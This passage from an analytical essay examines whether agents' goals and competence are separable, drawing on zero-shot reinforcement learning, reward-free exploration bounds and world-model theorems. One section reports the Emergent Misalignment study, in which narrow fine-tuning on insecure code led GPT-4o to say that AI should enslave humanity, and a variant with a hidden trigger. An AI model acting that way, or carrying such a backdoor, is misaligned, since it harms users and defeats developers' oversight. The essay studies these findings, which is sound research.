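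*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues for dependence in that more dangerous direction. An agent that tried to judge every course of action against one final goal would never finish. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10,000^500 = 10^2000 possible versions. The paper connects this with the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to ignore what is irrelevant. Animals escape it through what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, built-in preferences that rule out bad options early. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

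On this account, language models avoid an explosion of possibilities by learning from human writing, which carries people's values along with their knowledge. A model asked for a plan to maximise paperclip production considers only steps that seem plausible to it, and the paper puts the chance that it would propose human flesh as a raw material at zero. Forcing the model to serve a single goal would remove this filter and bring back the explosion, making a paperclip maximiser too inefficient to threaten anyone.

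The paper is right that capable agents need a filter. MuZero's policy prior is one, and its free search collapsed without it. But the prior favours actions that tend to earn reward in Breakout or Lunar Lander, which isn't a moral preference. A filter has to favour steps that work, and for a great many goals those steps are the same. Someone planning a burglary ignores sunspots and tree roots, just as someone with a harmless plan does. To rule out a capable agent with bad aims, the paper would have to show that any filter that selects for usefulness must also select for decency, and the size of the search space doesn't show that. Human writing isn't an especially decent filter either, since it includes a lot of crime fiction, war history and propaganda.

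### Traits that shift together

Experiments on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of examples) bear on whether a language model's values are that secure. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions chosen to bring out the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned by the researchers' scoring. Some said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave harmful advice. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers.

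Nobody had trained the model to hold opinions about humanity. Its behaviors seem to have changed together, which fits the third view well, because if traits are linked, a developer can't simply choose one goal or habit and leave the rest alone. The result also undermines the claim that a model trained on human writing will reliably produce decent continuations, since a modest amount of narrow training changed many of them.

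Two of the comparisons in the same study show that these traits can be separated, even though they are correlated. When the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, training on the same code didn't produce the broad change. And a model trained to write insecure code only after a particular trigger gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so the same weights could support either kind of conduct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good conduct were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

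It is harder to tell whether the models stayed as capable. Betley and colleagues left incoherent answers out of their count, so the misaligned answers were at least fluent and relevant. That is a rough test, because a model could lose a fair amount of skill at mathematics or programming and still write a clear paragraph. If the models did keep most of their ability, the result counts against the idea that values and skills depend on each other, because the models' values, or at least their conduct, would have changed a great deal while their skills stayed roughly the same.

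A change in a model's answers is also not necessarily a change in its final goals, and most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still ordinary. Linked traits would undermine the trainability claim only if some combination of goal and ability remained unstable under every kind of further training. Otherwise, they are a practical problem for developers, whose training may change a model much more than they intended.

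## What it costs to be competent at every goal

On all three views, trained agents are often incompetent outside their goal range, but the views have different implications for the resources needed to widen it. If agents fail because their training was narrow, broader training should fix the problem with a feasible amount of resources. If competence is tied to training goals, the resources needed should rise so steeply that nobody could widen the range much. Defenders who rely only on the existence claim can ignore how many resources are needed, but the stronger versions of the thesis may depend on it.

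### Storing answers or working them out

A planner with a replaceable objective has to search its world model as it acts, and the model has to be accurate enough for goals the planner may never receive. An amortised policy is much faster because training has already built the results of planning into its weights, so it doesn't need to search. However, those results suit the old goal and may be useless for a new one. Leaving out knowledge that the goal doesn't require reduces the resources needed even further.

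Designers who need an agent for one task, or a few similar ones, have good reason to accept limits on the goals it can pursue competently. An agent that can take on any objective is at one extreme of a trade-off, and there is no particular reason to expect efficient agents at that extreme.

The corridor of 20 cells, with its three possible moves, gives a rough idea of the sums involved.

| What the agent stores | Entries | Goals it covers | Work when a goal arrives |
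|---|---|---|---|
| The best move from each cell, for one goal | 20 | One fixed cell | None |
| The best move from each cell, for each of 20 goals | 400 | Any single cell | None |
| The best move from each cell, for every set of cells | About 21 million | Any set of cells, such as "5 or 15" | None |
| Where each move leads from each cell | 60 | Any set of cells | Planning |

The model of the corridor is much smaller than the table that covers the same goals, but the agent has to plan with it. Trying every sequence of 12 moves would take 531,441 simulated runs. Working backwards from the goal takes only about 1,100 predictions, and the agent can store the result as a 20-entry table for that goal. In a world too large to plan for every state in advance, the agent has to keep searching as it acts.

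Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, set a harder target. A zero-shot agent first learns about its environment without any reward. When it then receives a reward function, which gives a number to each state, it must act well with no further learning or planning. They point out that, if practicality didn't matter, one could simply list every possible reward up to some precision and learn the best policy for each. The 21-million-entry table is a small version of that list. Any more efficient method has to exploit the connections between goals. For example, knowing a good route from a to b and another from b to c helps in finding a route from a to c.

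### The experience needed to serve any reward

The corridor's 60-entry model takes little memory to store, but an agent has to explore to obtain it. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) calculated how much more an agent has to explore if it doesn't yet know its goal. In the exploration phase, the agent moves around and records what happens, without any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to find a nearly optimal policy from its records alone. This must work for every reward function, including one designed to exploit gaps in the records.

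The environment has S states and A actions, and each run lasts H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent's expected total must come within ε of the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of runs the agent needs in the worst case grows as follows:

- One reward, known in advance: S × A × H² / ε²
- Any reward, revealed afterwards: at least S² × A × H² / ε²

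The second expression is larger by a factor of S. With 100 states, 4 actions, runs of 10 steps and an allowed shortfall of 0.1, the formulas give 4 million runs for a known reward and 400 million for any reward. The formulas omit constants, so only the ratio of 100 means much.

The extra factor arises because an agent with a single reward needs to know only averages. If an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, an agent that has tried it 100 times will have visited about 63 of them. If a reward fixed in advance gives 1 in some particular 63 states and 0 elsewhere, the agent's estimate of the average reward will usually be within a few points of the true 63%, because its errors about individual states largely cancel out. But if someone chooses the reward after seeing the agent's records, and it gives 1 only in the states the agent visited, the agent will estimate an average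 of 100% when the truth is still about 63%. To avoid such errors for every possible reward, the agent needs an accurate probability for each destination, which takes more trials the more destinations there are. A value-equivalent model doesn't need this because its training goals determine which averages it has to get right.

To collect enough data, the algorithm that Jin and colleagues propose generates its own rewards. For each state and each step of a run, it creates a reward given only for being in that state at that step, and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find a policy that gets there. It then runs policies picked at random from this set and records the results. From the records it estimates where each action leads, and any standard planner can use those estimates with whatever reward is specified. The algorithm can ignore states that are nearly impossible to reach, since a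 state that no policy reaches more than once in a million runs can hardly affect the average score.

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many rewards the agent later has to optimize. Even if each state's reward can only be 0 or 1, 100 states allow 2^100 different rewards, roughly a million trillion trillion. Training a new agent from scratch for each goal would take 400 million runs for the first hundred goals. However, Jin and colleagues can't guarantee that their algorithm succeeds with 400 million runs. The algorithm's bound grows with H^5 instead of H², which multiplies the number of runs by 1,000 when each run lasts 10 steps, and it has further terms that matter when the required accuracy is low. The number of runs needed for competence at every goal lies somewhere between the two bounds.

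An agent may need much less experience to be competent at only some goals. Jin and colleagues left open whether their lower bound applies to an agent that has to serve only a smaller number of rewards fixed in advance. According to *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the experience needed for N such rewards typically grows with the logarithm of N. Going from a thousand goals to a million would only double the logarithm. This also fits the experience needed for competence at every goal, because the logarithm of 2^S is proportional to S.

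These are worst-case figures, and some worlds are far easier to learn. Every move in the corridor has a certain outcome, so an agent can learn the whole model by trying each of the 60 moves once. Other worlds are far harder because they have so many states. A camera image of only 10 by 10 black or white pixels can take 2^100 forms, too many for a method that has to visit each state separately. An agent in such a world has to generalise from the states it has seen to others, a problem Jin and colleagues leave for future work.

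### One set of weights for any reward

Forward-backward representations are meant to do this for every reward at once. They start from the successor measure M, which measures how often a policy will visit each state, with later visits counting for less.

An agent moves along three cells in a row, and its policy is to step right until it reaches cell 3 and then stay there. Each visit to a cell has a weight, which is multiplied by 0.9 for every further step into the future. Starting from cell 1, the agent visits cell 2 once, with weight 1, and is in cell 3 from then on, with weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 9. The row of M for cell 1 is therefore (0, 1, 9). Multiplying each entry by the reward in its cell and adding the results gives the policy's total discounted reward, whatever the rewards are. A reward of 1 in cell 3 only gives 9, and a reward of 5 in cell 2 only gives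 5.

A single row evaluates one policy, whereas different rewards call for different policies. The method therefore learns a whole family of policies, π_z, each labelled by a list of d numbers, z. It works in three steps:

1. **Training without rewards.** The agent learns two networks, F and B, from recordings, so that M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′), where M describes the policy π_z and each visit to s′ is weighted by how common that state is in the recordings. The forward network F summarises where the agent will go from here, and the backward network B describes each state as a destination.
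2. **Encoding the reward.** When a reward function R arrives, the agent computes z = E[R(s)B(s)], the average over recorded states of the reward times that state's B list.
3. **Acting.** In each state, it takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

The last step works because an action's value is the sum of future visits times rewards. If F · B replaces the visits, F factors out of the sum, leaving z. The action's value is therefore F(s, a, z) · z, and the agent can find the best action without search. If the approximation in the first step were exact for every z, the resulting policy would be optimal for every reward function.

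This applies Schaul and colleagues' dot product more widely, because B can turn any reward into a list, including rewards for several places at once or for avoiding a place. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the same three steps and stresses that the agent needs no further contact with its environment when given a new reward.

### Four states and two numbers

The weakness of the method lies in the length of the lists. Suppose there are four states, all equally common in the recordings, and that d is 2. Training has produced these lists:

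- State 1: B = (1, 0)
- State 2: B = (1, 0)
- State 3: B = (0, 1)
- State 4: B = (0, 1)

If the reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, the average of reward times B is a quarter of (1, 0), so z = (0.25, 0). If the reward is 1 in state 2 instead, z is again (0.25, 0). The agent receives the same instruction in both cases, so it behaves the same way and can't be fully competent at both goals unless the same behaviour serves both.

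It is possible to work out which reward the agent acts on instead. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward that a list z stands for as

B(s) · E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ z

Here E[BBᵀ] is a small table of the average products of B's entries. In this example its inverse doubles z, giving (0.5, 0), so the implied reward is 0.5 in states 1 and 2 and zero in the others. An agent asked to go to state 1 will therefore head for whichever of states 1 and 2 is easier to reach. The result is worse if the reward is 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, because the two contributions cancel, so z is (0, 0) and the agent has no preference.

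A third number would separate states 1 and 2, and a fourth would separate states 3 and 4. With fewer numbers than states, some different rewards must share a list. Touati and colleagues state more generally that with lists of d numbers, the policies are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. In a continuous world, covering every reward would require infinitely long lists.

Agents that have to reach single places can manage with much less. Touati and colleagues discuss a ring of n cells, which one could make by bending the corridor round so that cell 20 joins cell 1. An agent could use one feature per cell, but two are enough:

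φ(s) = (cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n))

These two numbers place each cell on a circle. They belong to a related method, successor features, in which the agent starts with a set of features and learns to predict their future totals. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) explains that such an agent is guaranteed to be optimal for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The reward for "be in cell 5" isn't such a sum, but the closest one peaks at cell 5 and falls smoothly away from it, and the best policy for that reward also takes the best route to the cell. Two numbers are therefore enough for all 20 goals. On a three-dimensional grid with 20 positions along each side, six numbers are enough for 8,000 goals.

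The saving disappears if the goal is to be in either cell 5 or cell 15. These cells are opposite each other on the ring, so their features cancel, and the agent receives the same list as for no reward. An agent can cover one well-organised kind of goal with very few resources, but covering every kind still takes many.

### How close one agent comes to the specialists

Touati and colleagues tested forward-backward representations and ten versions of successor features on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. The tasks included reaching 20 places in a maze and making a two-legged walker flip, a cheetah run backwards and a four-legged robot jump. These agents learned from recordings that contained no rewards. The researchers then specified each task by giving the agents 10,000 states with the reward for each or, in the maze, the target position. For comparison, they trained a standard algorithm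 separately on each task, using the same recordings with that task's rewards added.

The forward-backward agents averaged 81% of the specialists' scores, and 85% on recordings from an agent that had sought out novelty. They used lists of only 50 numbers, or 100 in the maze. Touati and colleagues suggest why such short lists can work. A physical system hardly moves in one small step, so a table of next states mostly maps each state to roughly itself, which is hard to compress. Over many steps, the futures of different states become more alike, and a few numbers can capture the main differences.

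Most of the successor-feature agents did well in some environments and badly in others. The only consistent version averaged 74%, and its features were the slowest-varying patterns of movement through the environment, such as the sine and cosine on the ring. Several others learned features that described each state accurately but were useless for planning. In the maze, a state is a pair of coordinates, x and y, so a network trained to summarise the state can add little to them. A reward built from those coordinates, ax + by, always rises in one direction, so it is a poor way to describe a target in the middle of the maze.

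Some of the missing 19% probably comes from faults in the method rather than from the breadth of goals. Zheng and colleagues examined the successor measures that these agents learn and found many negative values, which are impossible because an agent can't visit a state fewer than zero times. Other values were far too large. Enlarging the standard networks brought no measurable gain, but the researchers improved the results by using a network with attention, the mechanism behind most language models, and by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. Their method was the best or nearly the best on two sets of benchmark tasks.

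Poor recordings also hurt performance, more than the theory might suggest. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, removed every leftward move from maze recordings and asked agents to reach two targets. The standard forward-backward agent overestimated the value of moves it had never seen and reached neither target. A version that lowered the value of unseen moves reached both, so the recordings contained enough information to solve the task. On small or low-quality datasets, the standard agent's value estimates rose while its scores stayed low.

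Jeen also reports that agents first trained on a small set of random behaviour, then on a larger and better one, did no better after 250,000 steps than agents that started from scratch. The networks of Schaul and colleagues, by contrast, learned new goals much faster than untrained networks. The quality of the early data may explain the difference, but training for many rewards doesn't automatically speed up later learning.

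Better exploration can reduce the amount of experience needed. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of F and had the agent try the policies whose values the copies disagreed about most. The agent learned good policies from considerably less data than agents using other exploration methods. This approach concentrates exploration where the agent's predictions are most uncertain, whereas Jin and colleagues' algorithm spreads it over every state that matters.

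### Moving the cost around

Researchers have tried several ways to avoid the compromise, but these tend to have drawbacks of their own. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, compared three methods in a maze of four rooms and 104 states, small enough to calculate every error exactly. They separated the errors that come from describing the reward badly, failing to find the best policy, and learning the networks imperfectly.

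In the forward-backward agent, longer lists reduced the error in finding a policy but made the networks harder to train. A method that learned a separate set of predictions for each of a few policies had much smaller learning errors. But it could choose only among its stored policies, which became a bigger handicap as the range of possible rewards grew. The total error was similar for all three methods, and Di Ventura and colleagues conclude there is "no free lunch".

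They also point out that if "reward-free" training teaches an agent only what various policies do, without linking policies to rewards, the agent has to search through those policies when it is given a reward. It can skip the search and still be guaranteed an optimal policy only if it has practised on invented rewards and stored a policy for each. Forward-backward training does this by sampling many values of z, so these agents do have training goals, and they perform worse on rewards far from the ones they practised on. An agent meant for every goal can therefore still have a limited goal range, because it practised on only some goals.

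Two papers try to loosen this arrangement. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) identifies a circular dependency in the training. The forward network has to describe the policy, but it also defines the policy, so each keeps changing as the other learns. The paper proposes a simpler algorithm, which Di Ventura and colleagues describe as learning the visits of only the policy behind the recordings, then improving on that policy in a single step for each reward. This performs well in tests but no longer guarantees optimality. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) instead argues for an extra adaptation step that looks through the stored policies for a better one after the task arrives, which brings back some of the search that researchers had tried to eliminate.

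Even a perfect forward-backward agent would miss some goals, because a reward function can't express everything one might want. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, give an example with one state and two actions, where the goal is to use both actions equally often. If one action earns more than the other, the best policy always takes that action. If they earn the same, every policy is equally good, so the standard method may not find the even mixture.

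Bagatella and colleagues extend the method by rewarding some randomness during training. They prove that exact training produces a family of policies containing a nearly optimal one for any smooth function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. This extra breadth also requires some search, because the agent has to find the right policy in that family.

### Choosing which goals to cover

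With only 50 numbers to describe every reward, either the designers or the training process must determine which differences between rewards the agent keeps. Touati and colleagues expect that large problems will need some kind of prior assumptions. They describe an earlier agent that received camera images but whose B network received only the agent's position. This restriction made learning easier, but the agent could pursue only rewards that depended on position, and not, for example, a reward for a change elsewhere in the picture.

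*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that designers can choose an agent's features by directly optimising its average performance on future tasks, if they assume a distribution over those tasks. The paper notes that researchers usually don't train for this average because they don't know how future tasks will be distributed. One option is to assume white noise, in which the reward varies at random from place to place with no pattern.

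The choice may matter less than it appears. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derived the best features for three very different families of task: reaching a random state, collecting random rewards spread over the whole environment, and collecting a few scattered random rewards. The best features were the same for all three. This suggests some features reflect the structure of the environment and are useful for many kinds of goal, so it may be possible to widen goal ranges with few extra resources. But the proof assumes that the agent stays close to some reference behaviour, so it doesn't cover goals that require acting very differently. All three families are also random and favour no part of the environment, whereas the goals people care about may depend on a few rare distinctions that general-purpose features leave out.

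### What a finite price does to the thesis

The existence claim holds however much it takes to make one agent competent at every goal, because it allows a different agent for each goal. Even if no single agent could be competent at every goal, the four-state world would still contain an agent that goes to state 1 and another that goes to state 2, each with a list of features suited to its goal.

The no-extra-difficulty claim gains some support from the fact that the experience needed for one known reward, S × A × H² / ε², does not depend on what the reward is. Algorithms that reach this rate have the same guarantee for a silly goal as for a sensible one, at least in a world with few enough states to explore one by one. In Taylor's Minecraft example, training on a reward for finishing the game works badly. Jin and colleagues observe that agents that explore at random can take exponentially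 long to find a distant reward, while methods that deliberately seek out new states avoid this. Some of the disadvantage of such goals therefore comes from how the agent explores, and a better method could remove it.

However, the formula doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy if even that policy reaches the goal only once in a million runs, because doing nothing already scores within 0.1 of it. Minecraft also has far too many states for an agent to visit each one, and nobody has shown that all goals take about the same amount of training in worlds of that size.

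Much of the trainability claim depends on which agents need to be competent at many goals. An agent that only goes to cell 5 doesn't, but highly capable agents do because of their intermediate goals, so one that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases would need about the same amount of training for this breadth. If that amount really does grow only with the logarithm of the number of goals, adding one more goal to a million takes almost no extra training. That fits Arbital's argument that an extra aim at the end of a long chain makes little difference, although the logarithmic rate comes from small worlds in which the agent's experience covers everything that matters.

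If competence at every goal takes far more resources than competence at a few, this most weakens the convenient version of the constructive argument, in which one intelligence can serve any objective. Such a system would still be possible, but a designer with limited resources can often get better performance on the goals that matter by giving up competence at the rest. The shortcuts that save the most resources mix knowledge of the goal into the policy, the features and the world model. The most efficient agents may therefore be those whose objectives are hardest to replace.

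## Whether a trained agent's knowledge can serve goals it was not trained on

An agent that fails at a new goal may still have learned how its surroundings work. An engineer could then extract that knowledge and give it to a planner with a different objective, and the constructive argument would apply to trained agents as well as to designs on paper. But if the agent learned only what its old goals required, there is little to extract, and the engineer has to go back to training. People who blame narrow training expect an agent to lack knowledge of what it did not experience, while those who think competence depends on the training goals expect those goals to have shaped whatever the agent knows.

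### How choices between goals reveal a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. "World model" has many meanings, as Zhu explains, but in this proof it means an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every s, a and s′.

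The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, the agent must always see which state it is in, the transition probabilities must never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The corridor of 20 cells meets these conditions, but a world with a pit that has no way out, like the chasms in XLand, fails the last one.

Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as being in a certain state or taking a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

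For every goal up to depth n, a competent agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 48% of the time.

The proof uses alternatives to bring out what the agent expects to happen. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery at cell 14, so that a step right reaches cell 15 with probability 0.35 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An observer who doesn't know this number can see only what the agent does. The observer picks a number k and lets the agent satisfy its goal in either of these ways:

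- step left first, then try the slippery step 20 times and succeed at most k times
- stay still first, then try the slippery step 20 times and succeed more than k times

The agent's opening move commits it to one alternative. Each try adds two sub-goals (step right from cell 14, then get the required result), so the depth is 41 including the opening move. The chances for the relevant values of k are as follows.

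| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% |
| 6 | 42% | 58% |
| 7 | 60% | 40% |
| 8 | 76% | 24% |

A perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" for every k from 7 upwards. The observer divides the switching point, 7, by the number of tries, 20, and gets 0.35, the true probability. The match is exact because 20 × 0.35 is a whole number. In general, the agent switches at the median number of successes, which is never more than one away from the average.

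An imperfect agent gives a blurrier answer. If δ = 0.5, the agent may choose the worse alternative whenever its chance is at least half that of the better one. This allows either choice at k = 6 and k = 7, but not at 5 or 8. The agent therefore first chooses "at most k" at 6, 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate is 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40. For N tries and a true probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that

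|estimate − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.35 and δ = 0.5, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.15 for 20 tries and 0.015 for 2,000. Quadrupling the number of tries halves this bound. An agent that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 2,000 tries would still reveal the probability to within about 0.034.

The procedure can miss rare events. If the slippery step worked only 1% of the time, there would be an 82% chance that all 20 tries failed. An agent that believed the step was impossible would make the same choices as one that knew the true figure, so an agent doesn't need to know the figure to be competent at this depth.

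The observer can recover the whole model by repeating the test for every combination of cell, move and destination. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives the number of goals needed as about n × A × S², ignoring constants, for S states, A actions and n tries per goal. With 20 tries per goal, that is 20 × 3 × 400 = 24,000 goals for the corridor. A planner can then use the model for any objective.

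Richens and colleagues infer that an agent that learns certain sets of simple tasks has, in principle, enough knowledge for any task. This helps the constructive argument, because an agent with a limited goal range could still have all the knowledge a new objective needs. But the range has to include the right goals, such as betting on how often a step will succeed, and few researchers train agents to do that.

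### Agents that fail at some goals

The guarantee requires competence at every goal in the set, because total failure at even one makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. Richens and colleagues therefore also tested agents that did not meet this condition, in an environment with 20 states, five actions and random transition probabilities. These agents failed completely at some goals at every depth. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for three amounts of experience.

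| Steps of random experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error up to a point, after which the remaining error presumably came from the agent itself. Additional experience helped much more. *What Capable Agents Must Know* gives a theorem for this situation, where the agent only has to do well on average over the test goals.

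The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary trained agents than it looks, because the researchers designed its agents to build an explicit model from random exploration and plan with it. The procedure recovered that model from the agents' choices alone, but this doesn't show that an agent trained directly on goals would acquire one. The argument for that claim relies on the theorem, which has demanding conditions.

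### Agents with short horizons

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs no world model to look only one step ahead. Their myopic agent is optimal at every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", yet an observer can learn nothing about any single transition probability from its behavior.

Suppose such an agent in cell 14 steps right when its goal is to be in cell 15 next. This shows that stepping right is at least as good as staying still or stepping left, but not how good it is. The agent would make the same choice if stepping right worked 90% of the time and the alternatives never did. It could also make that choice if all three moves had the same 2% chance of working.

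Most agents in the goal-range experiments have a different kind of goal, such as moving an object to a position. Although such goals can take many steps to reach, a goal like "eventually be in cell 15" has a depth of one in the theorem's terms, so the main result doesn't cover it. Competence at these goals also shows very little by the theorem's standard, because they have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach cell 15 with probability 1, so it counts as perfect at all 20 destinations without knowing anything about the corridor.

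Real experiments do set time limits, and an agent that arrives on time must have learned something about routes, but the theorem does not measure how much.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. The limit is there because an ignorant agent can choose its opening move by tossing a coin. The two alternatives' chances of success add up to 100%, so the coin gives the agent a 50% chance of success whatever k is, which is at least half the best possible chance.

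With a smaller δ, the observer looks at which opening move the agent makes more often. If δ = 0.2, the agent has to lean towards the better alternative only when that alternative has more than a 62.5% chance. In the slippery corridor, this leaves it free to lean either way at k = 6 and k = 7, so the estimate could be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. An agent with the same δ that never randomises has to get both choices right. Cifuentes's bound on the error is

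√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For 20 tries, this is 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the agent that never randomises. It still shrinks towards zero as the number of tries grows, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting randomly.

The result also holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every cell looks the same. Such an agent can move at random, because it will eventually step right from cell 14 as many times as the goal requires. The only move it has to choose carefully is the first, and to choose correctly it has to know the probability. Cifuentes finds this somewhat counterintuitive and notes that it depends on defining the goals in terms of actual cells. An agent with goals about its own observations might not need to know the probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for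 slowness.

Competence in the theorem is very different from competence in a robot. An agent can be optimal at the goals in the proof while wandering aimlessly, as long as it bets well. The robot arms moved skilfully to their targets but were not required to bet. They may have had the knowledge to bet well, but success at reaching targets doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The original goals list every acceptable order of successes and failures, about a million orders for 20 tries. The new ones list only two, such as r successes in a row or 20 failures in a row. In the slippery corridor, the best possible chances are:

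- eight successes in a row: 0.000225
- 20 failures in a row: 0.000181
- nine successes in a row: 0.000079

A perfect agent prefers the successes when r is 8 and the failures when r is 9. The observer can infer from this that the probability is between 0.346 and 0.365. The error shrinks in proportion to log N / N, and the number of goals in the proof grows only in proportion to N. A similar result holds for imperfect agents with δ below 0.5, though they need to be competent at deeper goals.

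However, even the best agent would almost never achieve these goals. It would manage eight successes in a row only about once in 4,400 attempts, so training would rarely reward it, and checking its competence directly would take many thousands of runs. With the original goals, the better alternative always has at least a 50% chance of success. The new proof therefore requires competence at far fewer goals, but those goals would be much harder to train on.

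### How much a single goal reveals

These tests don't work on an agent with a fixed final goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier proofs recover the model by giving the agent different inputs and comparing its behaviour. The paper instead studies agents without such an input, whose knowledge must be in their memory of past experience.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate what the behaviour of a single-goal agent can reveal. Their observer knows nothing about the environment at first, then learns which policy is best for a particular reward. With S states and A actions, there are A^S policies that always take the same action in the same state. Harwood and colleagues prove that each of them is the best one in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning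 which is best therefore reduces the possibilities by a factor of A^S, which amounts to

S × log₂ A bits of information

The shares are equal because the labels on actions are arbitrary. If one policy is best in some environment, swapping the effects of the actions produces another environment in which a different policy is best.

An agent that chooses among three moves in each of 20 cells has about 3.5 billion possible policies, so knowing the best one gives at most 31.7 bits of information about the environment. If any move might lead to any cell, a model of the environment has 1,140 free probabilities. The agent's behaviour therefore supplies about a thirty-sixth of a bit for each, which isn't nearly enough to determine the model. Each further goal can add at most another 31.7 bits, so even ten goals would provide at most 317. An engineer who knew only how an optimal agent pursues one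 goal would have little information to give a planner with a different goal.

The figure is the same for every non-constant reward. By this measure, the best policy for a silly goal contains exactly as much knowledge as the best policy for a sensible one, which gives the no-extra-difficulty claim a little support. But the calculation treats all possible environments as equally likely, and in most of them the effects of actions are nearly random. The amount of knowledge could differ between goals in a more structured world, and the calculation doesn't measure how hard the knowledge is to acquire.

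### Knowledge that is accurate only in places

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, start from the fact that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They prove that any imperfect agent whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal will fall short of any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. Small weaknesses can compound. An agent that is 99% as good as the best at each stage of a task is only about half as good after 69 independent stages.

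Lu and colleagues test competence one transition at a time instead of requiring it everywhere. For each transition, they construct goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent does well on those goals, they certify the transition and can estimate its probability from the agent's choices, with an error of about 1/n plus a term proportional to δ. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, the error for certified transitions fell as the goals became deeper, while the error for the others stayed high at every depth.

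They also prove a limit on what an observer can learn from an agent's failures. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be good. In the slippery corridor, betting on more than 15 successes out of 20 is a terrible choice, but it would be an excellent one if the step worked 90% of the time. Without independent evidence about the floor, the observer can't tell a mistaken agent in this corridor from a well-informed agent in the less slippery one.

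Certification therefore needs an outside check, and Lu and colleagues use the true transition probabilities. In practice, an engineer might get them from a simulator or from records of past behaviour. Because the method needs these probabilities, it is more useful for auditing an agent's knowledge than for acquiring knowledge that nobody else has.

At best, the corridor agent trained only in cells 1 to 10 would do well at the test goals in those cells. An observer could then work out what each move does there, but not beyond cell 10, where the agent fails. The recovered model would not cover any new cells, but it would allow new kinds of goal in the old ones, such as visiting cells 3 and 9 in turn and pausing twice at each. An engineer might therefore get more variety from a narrow agent's knowledge than the agent itself displays.

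An agent's failure also doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have a good model but plan badly, in which case their method will underestimate what it knows. Examining the network's internal activity might reveal more. If the observer can assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, Richens and colleagues' method recovers that model, including its errors. This would help in understanding the agent, but a planner that used the model to pursue a new objective would inherit those errors.

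An agent also needs to know less to pursue a new goal in a familiar environment than to adapt to a new environment. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier work showing that agents have to know causes and effects to adapt to changed environments. Suppose a lamp is always on when a switch is up. A model that predicts both together is enough to plan for any goal as long as the wiring stays the same. If someone rewires the room, the agent needs to know whether the switch controls the lamp or the lamp controls the switch.

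### Planning with the recovered model

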